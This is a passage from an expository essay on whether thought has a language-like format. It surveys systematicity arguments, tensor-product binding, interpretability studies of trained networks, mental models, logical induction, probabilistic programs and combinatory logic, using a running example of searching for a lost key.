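- From a formula that begins "for every x", derive the same formula with a name in place of x.
- From "if A then B" and "A", derive "B".
- From "A or B" and "not A", derive "B".

Let Found(drawer) mean that the search of the drawer found the key. The agent starts with the first three of these formulas and derives the other three:

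1. In(key, drawer) or In(key, coat)
2. Searched(drawer) and not Found(drawer)
3. For every x, if Searched(x) and not Found(x), then not In(key, x)
4. If Searched(drawer) and not Found(drawer), then not In(key, drawer) (from 3)
5. Not In(key, drawer) (from 2 and 4)
6. In(key, coat) (from 1 and 5)

Someone could use the same steps to find a letter that is in either the desk or the bag. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) point out in *The best game in town* that the last step would work even if A and B were maps.

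### What a strict rule costs

The third formula is false, because a search of the drawer sometimes misses the key. Telling the agent whether the drawer is tidy or cluttered does not change the derivation, so the agent looks in the coat either way. This is the right choice if the drawer is tidy but the wrong one if it is cluttered, since the key then has an 82% probability of still being in the drawer. Even with a tidy drawer, the agent is certain of a conclusion that is only 69% likely. If the coat is empty, the agent can derive that the key is not there either, which contradicts its first formula. In standard logic, every formula follows from a contradiction.

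One repair is to use default rules, which apply unless the agent knows something to the contrary. Raymond Reiter formalized such rules in 1980. Our agent could assume that the key is not in a place it has searched, unless the place is cluttered. It could also assume by default that the key is in its usual place, the drawer, unless it has reason to think otherwise. These defaults give the right first choice in both cases. But the agent will keep returning to the cluttered drawer forever unless we add a rule for how many failed searches are enough to make it look elsewhere.

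Defaults can conflict too. In a standard example, Quakers are pacifists by default, Republicans are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. The agent then needs priorities among its defaults. Before applying a default, it also has to check that the default is consistent with everything it knows, and for first-order logic no procedure can always complete that check.

Another repair is to attach a probability to each formula. But the probabilities of two formulas don't determine the probability that both are true. If the probability that the key is in the drawer is 0.82 and the probability that the drawer is stuck is 0.5, the probability of both could be anything from 0.32 to 0.5. The agent has to store how the facts depend on one another, as a probabilistic world model does.

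An agent can become overconfident if it tries to simplify its reasoning by accepting every formula above some probability threshold, such as 0.9, and then reasoning strictly. If ten independent formulas each have a probability of 0.95, it would accept them all. It could then join them with "and" and treat the result as certain, although the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%.

A logic still has an advantage over a plain list of possible states. The third formula covers every place the agent might search, including places it has never heard of. A list would need more entries for each new place.

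### The argument from systematicity

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought must have a structure like this. They were arguing against connectionism, the attempt to model the mind with networks of simple units that pass activation along weighted connections. They started from three regularities. Thought is productive, since a person who can think about John's daughter can also think about John's daughter's daughter, and so on with no clear limit. Thought is also systematic, in that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can think that Mary loves John. Inference is systematic too, and anyone who can infer P from "P and Q" can infer M from "M and N".

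The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs their argument roughly as follows:

1. Minds have representational states, and a theory of cognition has to account for them.
2. Thought is productive and systematic, and inference is systematic, as a matter of psychological law.
3. An adequate theory must explain why this is a law.
4. Only representations with constituents and compositional meanings can explain it.
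5. A connectionist theory that includes such representations only describes how a network implements a language of thought.
6. A connectionist theory that leaves them out fails to explain the law.

Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that, although a network can be systematic, someone could just as well build one that represents John loving Mary but cannot represent Mary loving John. Connectionism therefore doesn't explain why all the minds we find are systematic. This standard is hard for either side to meet, because someone could also write a grammar for a mental language that allows "John" only before the verb and "Mary" only after it. Constituents make systematicity easy to achieve, but guaranteeing it requires a further assumption about the grammar.

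Critics attacked most of the premises. Some denied that thought is as productive or systematic as the second premise requires. Nobody displays an unlimited capacity for thought, and people depart from valid inference more often than they would if they followed rigid rules. Others looked for a different explanation of systematicity, suggesting that an animal that depends on tracking objects as their properties change might have to be systematic, whatever format it thinks in. The most technical reply, to the fifth premise, was that a network could have structured representations without implementing a classical symbol system.

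### Binding roles to fillers with numbers

Paul Smolensky developed this reply in 1990. He treated a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In "the dog chased the cat", the dog fills the role of chaser and the cat the role of chased. A network represents each filler and each role as a vector, a list of numbers. If it only added the vectors for the dog, the cat and chasing, the sum would be the same for "the cat chased the dog".

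Smolensky's solution was to multiply before adding. Suppose that the dog is (1, 2), the cat is (3, 1), the chaser role is (1, 1) and the chased role is (1, −1). To bind the dog to the chaser role, we multiply each number for the dog by each number for the role, which gives a grid of four numbers called a tensor product. We do the same for the cat and the chased role, then add the two grids:

| | Dog as chaser | Cat as chased | The dog chased the cat | The cat chased the dog |
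|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1, 1 | 3, −3 | 4, −2 | 4, 2 |
| Bottom row | 2, 2 | 1, −1 | 3, 1 | 3, −1 |

The two thoughts now have different grids. To find the chaser in the first one, we multiply each row by the chaser role, entry by entry, then add the products and halve the sum. The top row gives (4 − 2) ÷ 2 = 1 and the bottom row gives (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2, so the chaser is (1, 2), the dog. The same steps with the chased role give (3, 1), the cat. Exact recovery requires that no role vector is a combination of the others, so there can be only two roles if each is made of two numbers.

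Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that such a grid has constituents only in an extended sense. When someone writes a formula, its parts are also on the page, and a mechanism can respond to them. But no single number in the grid for "the dog chased the cat" stands for the dog. If the network has to extract a symbol for the dog before it can reason about the dog, then its reasoning operates on the extracted symbols, and the network implements a classical system.

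David Chalmers and others disagreed, arguing that a network can operate on such representations without taking them apart. In our grids, for example, reversing the signs in the right-hand column of "the dog chased the cat" produces "the cat chased the dog", and the same operation works for any two animals. The operation responds to structure without producing a separate symbol for either animal.

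Murat Aydede accepted this but questioned whether the result is an alternative to a language of thought. On his view, placing symbols side by side is only one physical way to realise constituents, and a grid is another. The dispute is then partly about what "implement" means. But if a format is defined by the transformations it permits, grids and formulas do differ. A filler in a grid can be halfway between a dog and a cat, which is impossible in a formula because it has to contain one name or the other. Nesting also needs more space in a grid than in a formula. If each role is a vector of ten numbers, every further level of roles within roles makes the grid ten times larger.

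### Roles and fillers in trained networks

Smolensky's proposal described how to design a network to hold structure. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky (2026), asked whether ordinary networks learn to hold structure without being designed to. They specified which roles and fillers an input contains, then looked for vectors that would reproduce the network's internal activity as a sum of bound pairs. They then replaced the network's activity with this approximation and checked whether the network still gave the right answer.

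They began with small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. The role of each letter was its position, counted from both ends of the list. Across four network designs and three tasks, the networks gave fully correct answers from the approximations at least 97.3% of the time on average. Approximations that gave every letter the same role did badly for these networks. They worked well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order doesn't matter, so the method doesn't find positions in every network.

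The researchers then studied the OpenAI language model GPT-OSS-20b on arithmetic, syllogisms, short computer programs and three ways of rewriting English sentences. At every layer, they replaced its representations of the variable parts of the input with approximations. Its accuracy on each task stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original. The best approximations used roles specific to the task, such as the second letter in the list that is the value of x.

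If the model uses these pairs, subtracting one and adding another should change its answer in a predictable way. McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit, which had the intended effect 90.3% of the time on average:

- Given −2 + 3 × −4, they replaced the 3 with an 8, and the answer changed from −14 to −34. Edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time.
- In the programming task, the model had to apply a function to one of two lists, named x and y. Changing which list the function received worked 96% of the time, and moving a letter from one list to the other worked 95% of the time.
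- Moving an adjective, so that "the economists stopped the polite tourists" became "the polite economists stopped the tourists", worked 98% of the time. Moving a prepositional phrase worked 89.2% of the time.

After the edits to the lists, the model treated the same name as having a different value, which is evidence of variable binding. Editing only the representation of the target word or number changed what it was almost as reliably as wider edits did, but changed its role much less often. The model therefore seems to store structure across its representations of many words.

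A network could produce many of these results by storing "dog as chaser" and "dog as chased" as two unrelated items. To rule this out, the researchers fitted their approximations without certain pairs, such as the letter C in third position, and tested them on inputs that contained those pairs. If the pairs were unrelated items, an approximation missing three of them could at best guess their arrangement, and would be right one time in six. The approximations did much better for nearly all the networks, and for every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic.

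This is strong evidence of reusable roles and fillers, at least for inputs with a clear structure that the researchers could specify in advance. It is weaker evidence for an internal logic, which also needs rules of inference. The method describes the representations but not how the network builds them or what operations it performs on them.

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, studied those operations by training a transformer on programs that set variables equal to numbers or other variables. The task required following chains of up to four steps and ignoring irrelevant chains. The network guessed at first, then relied on a shortcut that favoured early lines, and finally learned a general method. Interventions showed that it used its internal activity as a memory with addresses, from which specialised components copied values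 to where they were needed.

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found a related division of labour in models completing patterns such as ABA. They describe early components that turn words into abstract variables, later ones that predict the next variable, and still later ones that look up the word bound to it. This is closer to a rule that applies by form, though it is far simpler than the rules of a full logic.

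McCoy and colleagues don't conclude that networks implement symbol systems exactly. One reason is a test in which they trained a separate network to reconstruct sentences from a language model's activity at the final full stop. It reconstructed 71% of complex sentences perfectly from the actual activity in the middle of GPT-OSS, and 96% from the role-and-filler approximation of that activity. They infer that the activity has a symbolic structure with noise in it. Some of this "noise" may be information that serves other purposes, and they too suggest that departures from exact symbols could be useful.

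Networks also often fail on new combinations. A network that was trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject may make mistakes when the word is an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop compositional representations only for combinations that occurred in training. If so, a system can have the constituents that Fodor and Pylyshyn required and still lack the systematicity those constituents were supposed to explain.

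### Six marks of a language of thought

For human and animal minds, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues put less weight on systematicity. Maps and other formats can be compositional too, so they look instead for six properties that tend to occur together in a language of thought:

- **Discrete constituents:** representations have parts that can be removed separately, as words can from a phrase.
- **Role-filler independence:** John is the same constituent whether he loves or is loved, and each role is the same whoever fills it.
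- **Predicate-argument structure:** a predicate applies to an argument to make something true or false.
- **Logical operators:** there are symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if".
- **Inferential promiscuity:** representations are available for inference automatically and without the help of natural language.
- **Abstract content:** a symbol can stand for a bottle without specifying its shape or colour.

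On their view, tensor products lack role-filler independence because binding doesn't preserve the original elements. The numbers in the grid don't preserve them, but the dog vector we recover is the same in either role. The objection therefore depends on whether a constituent has to be visibly present or only recoverable.

Some of their best evidence comes from vision. People can keep track of an object while its features change, which suggests that the mind represents the object separately from its features. The logical structure of what people read also affects attitudes they hold without deliberating, and it should have little effect if those attitudes were only associations between ideas. People can also learn concepts defined with "and", "or" or "all". Mandelbaum and colleagues add evidence from other species, some of which apparently reason by exclusion. Paper wasps seem able to infer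 that A ranks above C from A ranking above B and B above C. But an animal could do this by placing A, B and C along a line, so the inference alone doesn't show that wasps have anything like sentences.

Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, argues that a format could have all six properties and still not be language-like. A visual system can bind a colour to an object without forming a sentence, and a simple neural network can perform an operation equivalent to "or" without containing a symbol for it. He also requires that some constituents act as subjects and predicates, that these combine into simple sentences, and that simple sentences combine into complex ones.

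Piccinini applies the same test to work by Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, who compare human thought to a programming language. People remember regular sequences such as AABBAABB, and regular shapes such as zigzags, better than irregular ones. Brain recordings suggest that they store the repetitions in compressed form. Monkeys either lack this ability or acquire it more slowly. Piccinini points out that these findings fit compression in a language, in a program or in ordinary neural activity that resembles neither.

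The evidence that satisfies him mostly involves natural language. People understand and produce speech, many experience an inner monologue, and some of their thoughts have grammatical features such as tense. He concludes that some human thought is language-like, but that the brain does not process it as a digital computer would. Digital symbols have to belong to a limited number of types and occur in a definite order. A neuron either fires or doesn't, but the rate and timing of its firing matter, and both vary continuously. Brains also have no known memory separate from the parts that do the processing.

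Two readers of a draft objected that large groups of neurons could still act together as a machine with discrete symbols, just as ordinary computers do using continuous voltages. Piccinini replies that engineers need precise clocks and control systems to make voltages work this way, and that nobody has found their equivalents in the brain. His reply is convincing against the idea that the brain runs stored programs, but less convincing against the idea that it uses approximately discrete symbols, which his own view allows. The results on trained networks show that continuous activity can carry approximately discrete structure, although they don't show that brains use it.

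Chalmers, in *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, separates the claim that thought has structured representations from the claim that thinking is computation over symbols. He rejects only the second, and reads Quilty-Dunn and colleagues as defending only the first. According to Piccinini, they replied by endorsing a computational version too. The evidence they collected is mostly about structure, so it supports the claim about representations better than the claim about computation. Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, also doubts some of the structure. He argues that discrete constituents, role-filler independence and logical operators all lead to predictions that fit human thought poorly, and that the hypothesis describes how people ought to think.

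### Rules or models of possibilities

Deduction is the obvious place to look for logical operators in human thought. According to theories of mental logic, people reason by applying valid rules to the form of what they hear, much as in the derivation about the key. On these theories, a problem is hard if it takes many steps or requires rules that people don't find easily.

The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird proposed that people build mental models instead. Each model represents one way for the premises to be true. Given "the key is in the drawer or the coat", a person makes one model with the key in the drawer and another with it in the coat. Learning that the key is not in the drawer eliminates the first model, and the person gets the answer from the second without needing a rule about "or". On this account, a problem's difficulty depends on the number of models. Three unrelated "or"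 statements allow at least eight possibilities, even if a rule would give the answer in a single step.

In Johnson-Laird's theory, people usually represent what is true in each possibility and leave out what is false. This saves effort, but it should lead to predictable mistakes, which he called illusory inferences. Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird (2000), in *Illusions in Modal Reasoning*, used problems like this one. Only one of these statements about a hand of cards is true:

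- There is a king or an ace, or both.
- There is a queen or an ace, or both.
- There is a jack or a ten, or both.

Nearly everyone says that there could be an ace. This is wrong, because an ace would make the first two statements true, and only one of the three can be. People who consider the first statement imagine a hand with an ace and forget that the second must then be false. They do much better on similar problems in which forgetting what is false doesn't affect the answer.

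A theory with only valid rules doesn't predict that nearly everyone will confidently give the same wrong answer. Its defenders can reply that people misunderstand "only one is true" and then reason validly from the wrong premises. This is possible, but the theory would still need to explain why people misunderstand it in the same way. The illusions are therefore good evidence against the view that unaided reasoning uses only valid rules, but weaker evidence against logical symbols in general, because Johnson-Laird's models can also include a symbol for "not".

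### Prices for sentences that nobody has proved

An agent that reasons without mistakes may still lack the time to work out everything that follows from what it knows. Suppose it knows that a housemate has hidden the key in the coat if the ten-thousandth digit of π is odd and in the drawer if it is even. This settles where the key is, but without calculating the digit, the agent can't tell which place it is. Standard probability theory can't represent this uncertainty, because it requires a probability of 1 for everything that follows from what the agent knows. A probability of one half for each place seems more sensible, but we then need to explain why.

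*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) models a reasoner's credences as market prices. Each day, the market sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence, and that price is the reasoner's credence in the sentence. It buys a ticket that pays 1 if the sentence is true. Traders buy and sell these tickets using any strategy they can compute in a reasonable time, while a slow process proves one theorem after another.

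At any point, some sentences are still undecided, so the value of a trader's tickets depends on which of them turn out to be true. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no such trader can exploit them.

Suppose a sentence and its negation both cost 0.4. A trader can buy both tickets for 0.8, and one of them is sure to pay 1, so the trader gains 0.2 and could repeat this every day. To prevent this, the two prices must eventually add up to nearly 1. Now suppose the market keeps charging 0.7 for the claim that a digit of π is odd, for digits further and further along. If about half of these digits are odd, a trader who sells the tickets gains 0.2 on average from each. If no feasible strategy can find a pattern in the digits, the price must approach one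 half, as we wanted for the key.

The criterion also requires prices to reflect patterns before proofs are found. If a quick procedure generates an endless series of provable statements, a trader can buy each one as it appears. The prices of new statements in the series must then approach 1, even if proving them would take far longer than the reasoner has. In the long run, the prices form a consistent set of probabilities, with values strictly between 0 and 1 for statements that the axioms can neither prove nor refute.

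Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the criterion. It includes more and more traders over time, and each day it computes prices at which all of them together could make almost no profit. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees are about the long run, so the price of a given sentence on a given day could be badly wrong. It is therefore not a realistic model of a mind, but it does show that a reasoner can learn logical relations as patterns. Nobody has to give the market the rule that "if A then B" and "A" imply "B". If the prices of the first two stay high and the price of B stays low, a trader can profit by buying B, so the prices come to conform to the rule.

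## Probabilistic programs, which combine the three formats

A probabilistic program makes random choices as it runs, so running it many times produces a distribution of outcomes. Such a program can contain reusable routines, represent uncertainty about the world, and apply "and", "or" and "not" to anything it computes. Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum, in *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, propose that human concepts are functions in a language for writing these programs. Each function takes inputs, may make random choices, and returns an output. A set of functions makes up a world model, and a thinker reasons by working out how the random choices probably came out, given what the thinker has observed.

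### The shed key as a program

In the program below, flip(p) is true with probability p. "Remember" means the program makes a random choice once and then reuses the result.

```
place_of(item)     = remember: if flip(0.9) then drawer else coat
cluttered(place)   = remember: flip(0.5)
miss_rate(place)   = if place is coat then 0
                     else if cluttered(place) then 0.5
                     else 0.05
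finds(item, place) = place_of(item) is place
                     and not flip(miss_rate(place))

observe:  cluttered(drawer) and not finds(key, drawer)
ask:      place_of(key)
```

The first four definitions are general knowledge, and the last two lines describe the present problem. Running the definitions forward once produces one possible world, such as one where the key is in the drawer, the drawer is cluttered, and the search misses the key. The simplest way to reason backward is to run the program many times, throw away every run that doesn't fit the observation, and see where the key is in the rest. Of 2,000 runs, about 550 would fit, and the key would be in the drawer in about 450 of those, which matches the 82% from Bayes' rule. Goodman and colleagues point out that this guess-and-check procedure is itself a short program in the same language, so the language needs no separate feature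 for conditioning.

Like the "fetch" frame, the routine "finds" works for glasses or an umbrella as well as a key. The flips supply the probabilities that the frame lacked. The observation is a logical formula and could be much longer, such as "the key is not in the coat, or the glasses are in the drawer". Unlike the strict rule in the internal logic, the program allows for misses.

The word "remember" saves work and also keeps the key in one place. Without it, the key could be in the drawer the first time the program looked up its location and in the coat the second time. The flip inside "finds" is not remembered, so each search of the drawer has a fresh chance of success, and it can make sense to search again. If we added "remember" there, a search that missed the key once would miss it every time, and searching again would be pointless.

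An observation that is impossible under the program causes a different kind of failure from a contradiction in logic. If someone observes that the key is in neither the drawer nor the coat, no run matches the observation, so guess-and-check never finishes.

### Tests on people

Goodman and colleagues test the proposal with a program about tug-of-war. Each player has a fixed strength, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. In any match, a player has a 10% chance of being lazy and pulling at half strength, and the team with the greater total pull wins. If Bob and Mary beat another pair, the program's estimate of Bob's strength rises from 10 to about 11. If Bob and two teammates beat a team of six, it rises to about 13. The program handles the second case without new definitions, whereas a fixed network of variables would need new ones for every additional player.

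In a 2012 experiment, participants saw the results of three matches from a ping-pong tournament and rated one player, A. Depending on the tournament, A beat the same opponent three times, beat three different opponents, or beat one opponent who then beat two others. The program's estimates correlated with the average human ratings at 0.98 (1 would be a perfect correlation). A second experiment added a truthful commentator, who might report that A's opponent had been lazy in one match, and the correlation was 0.97. The median correlation with individual participants was 0.92 in the first experiment and 0.86 in the second, so averaging alone does not explain the fit.

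These figures are impressive for such a short program, but the experimenters had told participants its main assumptions, including that strength is fixed and that players occasionally underperform. The results show that people draw sensible conclusions from a model of this kind, but provide less evidence about whether they would have built it unaided. They also provide little evidence about format, because Goodman and colleagues intend their programs to capture what people know and what they infer from it, not the steps by which they infer it. In Marr's terms, the results are mostly evidence about the computational level.

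Judgments about causes come closer to the middle level. In one experiment, people watched ball A hit ball B, which then rolled through a gate. The balls moved identically in two versions, but in one a brick would have blocked B if A had not hit it. People were more willing to say in that version that A caused B to go through the gate. Their judgment evidently depended on what would have happened without the collision, which they never saw. A program can work out what would have happened by keeping the random choices that fit what actually happened, changing one event, and rerunning everything that depends on it. Our agent could use the same method to work out whether it would have found the key in a tidier drawer.

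### Turning sentences into programs

*From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) proposes that understanding a sentence means translating it into a piece of a probabilistic program. The paper calls this rational meaning construction. A meaning function translates the sentence, and an inference function works out what follows. The paper uses a large language model trained on code for the first and a probabilistic programming language for the second.

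Each kind of sentence becomes a different part of the program. "Searches of messy drawers often fail" would add or change a definition, "the drawer is a mess" would become an observation, and "is the key in the coat?" would become a question. The language model only has to translate the sentences, and the program keeps the answers consistent with each other.

The translation can still decide the outcome. Suppose a housemate comes out of the kitchen and says "it's not in the drawer". If the listener translates this as "not finds(key, drawer)", a cluttered drawer remains the best place to look. Translating it as "place_of(key) is not drawer" rules the drawer out. The listener can therefore repeat the mistake in the strict logic's third formula when interpreting the sentence, and careful inference afterwards will not correct it.

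Wong and colleagues present their examples as illustrations of a research programme, not tests of it. Tenenbaum's *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026) describes some later tests. In one, people read descriptions of red and yellow blocks stacked on a table and judged whether mostly red or mostly yellow blocks would fall off if someone bumped the table. A language model turned each description into several simulation programs. The programs' averaged results predicted people's judgments almost as well as an earlier model had predicted judgments about pictures of such scenes.

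Tenenbaum claims more broadly that minds can model the world before they have language, and that language then lets them share models and build new ones. He acknowledges that scientists wrote at least part of the code for each successful model, and nobody does this for a child. In response, his group proposes a "model synthesis architecture", in which a mind builds a small program for each problem instead of keeping a single program for everything it knows. It retrieves fragments of earlier models, assembles a program with only the variables that seem relevant, and discards it afterwards.

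The first prototype answers questions about races between teams. The researchers asked one group of people to invent new facts that might matter, such as that a competitor had a stomach virus or had slept badly, and gave these facts to another group and to the prototype. The prototype's judgments were much closer to people's than those of a language model reasoning in words alone. Tenenbaum calls the work preliminary, and the essay gives no correlations to compare with the 0.98 from the ping-pong experiment. The prototype's language model supplies the idea that a virus makes people weaker, along with a guess at how much. If the prototype resembles a mind, much of that mind's knowledge is in a network with no obvious program-like structure, and the mind builds programs from it as needed.

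### Logic, number and kinship from two rules

All the programs so far start with ready-made pieces such as numbers, "and" and "not". Piantadosi (2020), in *The Computational Origin of Representation*, asks whether a mind could start without them. One reason to ask is evidence that children under three do not reason by elimination, which is how our agent inferred that the key was in the coat. If these children lack the concept "or", they must acquire it later.

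Piantadosi uses combinatory logic, a system from the early twentieth century with only two basic symbols, each with one rule:

- K x y becomes x.
- S x y z becomes (x z)(y z).

K keeps the first of two inputs and drops the second. S gives a copy of its third input to each of the other two. Neither symbol means anything by itself, but logicians proved that combinations of them can carry out any computation.

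To learn a concept, a mind would look for combinations that behave like the thing it has observed. Suppose it has noticed only that spring comes after winter. It could use K for winter, S for spring and (K S) for "the season after". Applying "the season after" to winter gives K S K, which becomes S, or spring. Truth and falsehood work in the same way. If "true" is (K K), "false" is K, and "not" is S (S K S) (K K), then "not true" runs as follows:

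1. S (S K S) (K K) (K K)
2. (S K S (K K)) ((K K) (K K)), by the rule for S
3. (K (K K) (S (K K))) ((K K) (K K)), by the rule for S
4. (K K) ((K K) (K K)), by the rule for K
5. K, by the rule for K

The result is "false". Nothing in the system contained the idea of negation beforehand. On Piantadosi's account, "not" gets its meaning from how it acts on "true" and "false", a view philosophers call conceptual role semantics.

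Piantadosi wrote a search program that takes a set of facts and looks for combinations that satisfy all of them, favoring those that run quickly. It found a "next number" operation from the order of the first few number words, and this operation continues indefinitely past the examples. It found a loop from facts about the seasons, and an operation that stays at "many" from a counting system with words only for one, two and many. It also encoded family relations, the moves of rock-paper-scissors and part of Boston's subway map.

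The family example also shows a weakness. In one solution, the search encoded Barack as S and "father" as (K S), which ignores whatever comes next and returns S. This is correct for both daughters in the example, but it also makes Barack the father of his wife and of himself. The search had found the simplest summary of a few facts about one household, not a concept of fatherhood. More varied facts would rule this solution out, but they would also make the search harder. The computation required seems to grow exponentially, so 100 candidates for each of eight symbols would give 10¹⁶ combinations. Piantadosi shows that a mind could acquire logic without starting with it. He doesn't claim that people search like this or that brains use S and K in particular. *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* applies combinatory logic to human learning, but for convenience it starts with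 several ready-made terms, including addition, multiplication and the numbers from 0 to 3.

### What universality leaves of a claim about format

Adding a fair coin to a universal system makes it universal for probabilities too. Goodman and colleagues show how to simulate a coin of any computable weight with fair flips. For a coin that comes up true 90% of the time, a program compares 0.9 in binary, 0.1110011…, with a second number whose binary digits it generates one at a time from fair flips. It stops at the first digit that differs, which takes two flips on average, and returns "true" if the second number is smaller. A more complex argument of the same kind shows that fair flips and functions are enough to represent every probability distribution that a computer can calculate.

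A probabilistic program can therefore imitate any library, world model or system of formulas that a computer could run. The other formats can also imitate any probabilistic program if they are rich enough. A set of formulas can describe how a program runs step by step, and a world model can treat the program's memory as a hidden state. Simple versions of these formats, such as a fixed list of frames or a table of eight probabilities, can't imitate every program, and no real mind has the unlimited memory that the theorems assume.

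Imitation requires an interpreter, a set of instructions in one language for carrying out expressions in another. This limits how much the choice of language can matter:

length in language A ≤ length in language B + length of an interpreter for B written in A

Suppose the interpreter takes 500 symbols. A single thought that takes 20 symbols in B could then take 520 in A. But a mind needs only one copy of the interpreter, so a thousand such thoughts would take at most 20,500 symbols in A, compared with 20,000 in B. The more thoughts the mind stores, the smaller the relative difference in length.

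The difference in speed doesn't shrink in this way, because the interpreter has to run every time. If it needs ten steps for each step of the original, a 20-step thought takes 200 steps. Piantadosi suggests a measure that halves the initial probability of a hypothesis for each additional symbol and each additional step. On that measure, the 180 extra steps alone would make the thought less probable by a factor of 2¹⁸⁰, and a learner would almost never consider it.

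So the claim that people think in programs is empty if it means only that programs could express what people think, because sentences could too, and so could S and K. It is informative about format only if it predicts which thoughts are short, fast or easy to learn. Piantadosi makes the same point about his own system. Infinitely many sets of basic symbols can compute the same things as S and K, and evidence could distinguish them only by which concepts each makes easier to learn. Learning also shortens some thoughts, because once a mind has stored a useful routine, as DreamCoder does, it can reuse that routine in other thoughts. The range of possible thoughts stays the same.

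### Concepts as vectors

In a later paper, *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues argue that a concept is a point in a space with perhaps thousands or millions of dimensions. This seems to compete with the view that concepts are symbols. Much of their evidence concerns similarity, which definitions don't explain well. People are faster to accept that a robin is a bird than that a goose is, and they treat some even numbers as more typical than others, though "even" has a strict definition. If concepts are points, "robin" can be closer to "bird" than "goose" is. The psychologist Roger Shepard placed colours in a space using people's ratings of how similar they are, and the colours formed a circle.

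Differences between points can also represent relations. In some models of word meaning, subtracting "car" from "cars" and adding the result to "apple" gives a point near "apples". Piantadosi and colleagues mention that other geometric methods fit human analogies better than this one, but their argument holds as long as some operation on vectors works.

They hold that this view is compatible with symbols because vectors can represent them. Smolensky's grids, which bind fillers to roles, belong to a family of methods that can encode trees, logic and universal programming languages as operations on vectors. Piantadosi had already outlined how a network could use such grids to apply the rules for S and K. In both papers, a representation gets its meaning from its part in a larger computation. For example, a computer without built-in fractions can store ¾ as the pair (3, 4), and the 3 counts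 as the numerator only because the operations for adding and multiplying treat it as one.

Piantadosi and colleagues say that their claim is about Marr's middle level and not only about hardware. But if vectors can encode any program, calling concepts vectors rules out very little. An ordinary computer's memory is also a long list of numbers. The role of distance gives the claim content. If concepts are vectors in an interesting sense, a mind should treat nearby concepts alike without extra work, and a slightly damaged concept should still be roughly right.

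It is uncertain whether one representation can have both this smoothness and the full power of programs. In the earlier paper, Piantadosi observed that a small change in what someone sees usually changes their representation of it only slightly, while one new fact can change a whole system of S's and K's. He suspected that no universal language has meanings that vary smoothly with the form of its expressions. A mind might avoid this problem by keeping smooth vectors for single concepts and building exact structures from them when it needs to reason, but then it would have two formats.

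### The cost of inference

The main difficulty with probabilistic programs is that allowing any program makes it impossible to guarantee an answer. Some programs never stop, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. Even programs that always stop can be too hard to reason about. Suppose a program flips 30 fair coins and the observation is a complicated formula that only one of the 2³⁰ outcomes satisfies. Guess-and-check would need about a billion runs on average to find that outcome. Other methods are faster on many formulas, but no known method is fast on all of them.

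One response is to accept approximate answers. A sampler can keep a run that fits and change one random choice at a time, favouring changes that make the run more probable, instead of starting again after every failure. In the Plinko-like puzzles that Goodman and colleagues describe, a ball falls past obstacles and the reasoner must infer where it started. Two hundred samples were enough to show three plausible starting points, one in the middle and one near each side. The method works well when small changes lead from one good explanation to another. In the example with 30 coins, a run with 29 coins right may look no better than any other, so nothing guides the changes.

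Another option is to learn to guess. Much as DreamCoder does, a mind could run its programs forward to make practice problems, then train a network to infer the hidden state behind each observation. It could then answer familiar kinds of question almost at once. But the guesses may be poor in unfamiliar situations, where a general program was supposed to help. A mind that relied mostly on guesses would also seldom run its programs.

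Tenenbaum's small, temporary models reduce the computation needed by leaving out most of the world. Someone looking for a key doesn't need to consider the weather. But the mind then has to choose the relevant variables before it reasons, which is the problem Minsky and Schank faced in choosing a frame. A model that omits the housemate who moves keys will give an answer quickly, but the answer may be wrong.

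Another approach is to restrict the language itself. The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy uses the name "frugal compositional languages" for an approach of this kind, which looks for languages whose expressions still combine into larger ones but which keep learning and inference tractable. For ten objects in 20 possible places, for example, a language that treats their locations as independent needs only 200 probabilities, instead of one for each of the roughly 10¹³ arrangements. But it can't express the thought that the key is usually wherever the glasses are. A useful language would have to allow some of these connections but not all of them. Unlike the proposal that a mind uses a universal language, the proposal that it uses a restricted one would be a definite claim about format, since there would be thoughts the mind could not have.

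## Beliefs and desires as a description of the whole system

People predict one another's actions every day without knowing what programs, models or formulas are in anyone's head. If a neighbour wants to open her shed and thinks the key is in the drawer, we expect her to go to the drawer. Philosophers call wanting and thinking propositional attitudes because each relates a person to a proposition, such as "the shed is open". These predictions might succeed because minds store and consult separate beliefs and desires, or only because the behaviour of the whole person fits a certain pattern.

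### Attitudes and their contents

Belief and desire both come in degrees. After one failed search of a cluttered drawer, our agent has a credence of 0.82 that the key is still there. Utilities, unlike credences, have no natural zero or unit, so doubling them all would change nothing about the agent. An intention is a commitment to act, so although an agent can want both to open the shed and to stay indoors, it can't sensibly intend both. A supposition is a proposition adopted for the sake of argument, as when the agent works out where it would look next if the coat turned out to be empty.

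Attitudes can be occurrent (active at the moment) or dispositional (ready to become active). A sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers suggests that a neural network would hold occurrent attitudes in its activity and dispositional ones in its parameters. A method that reads only activity would therefore miss most of what a network believes.

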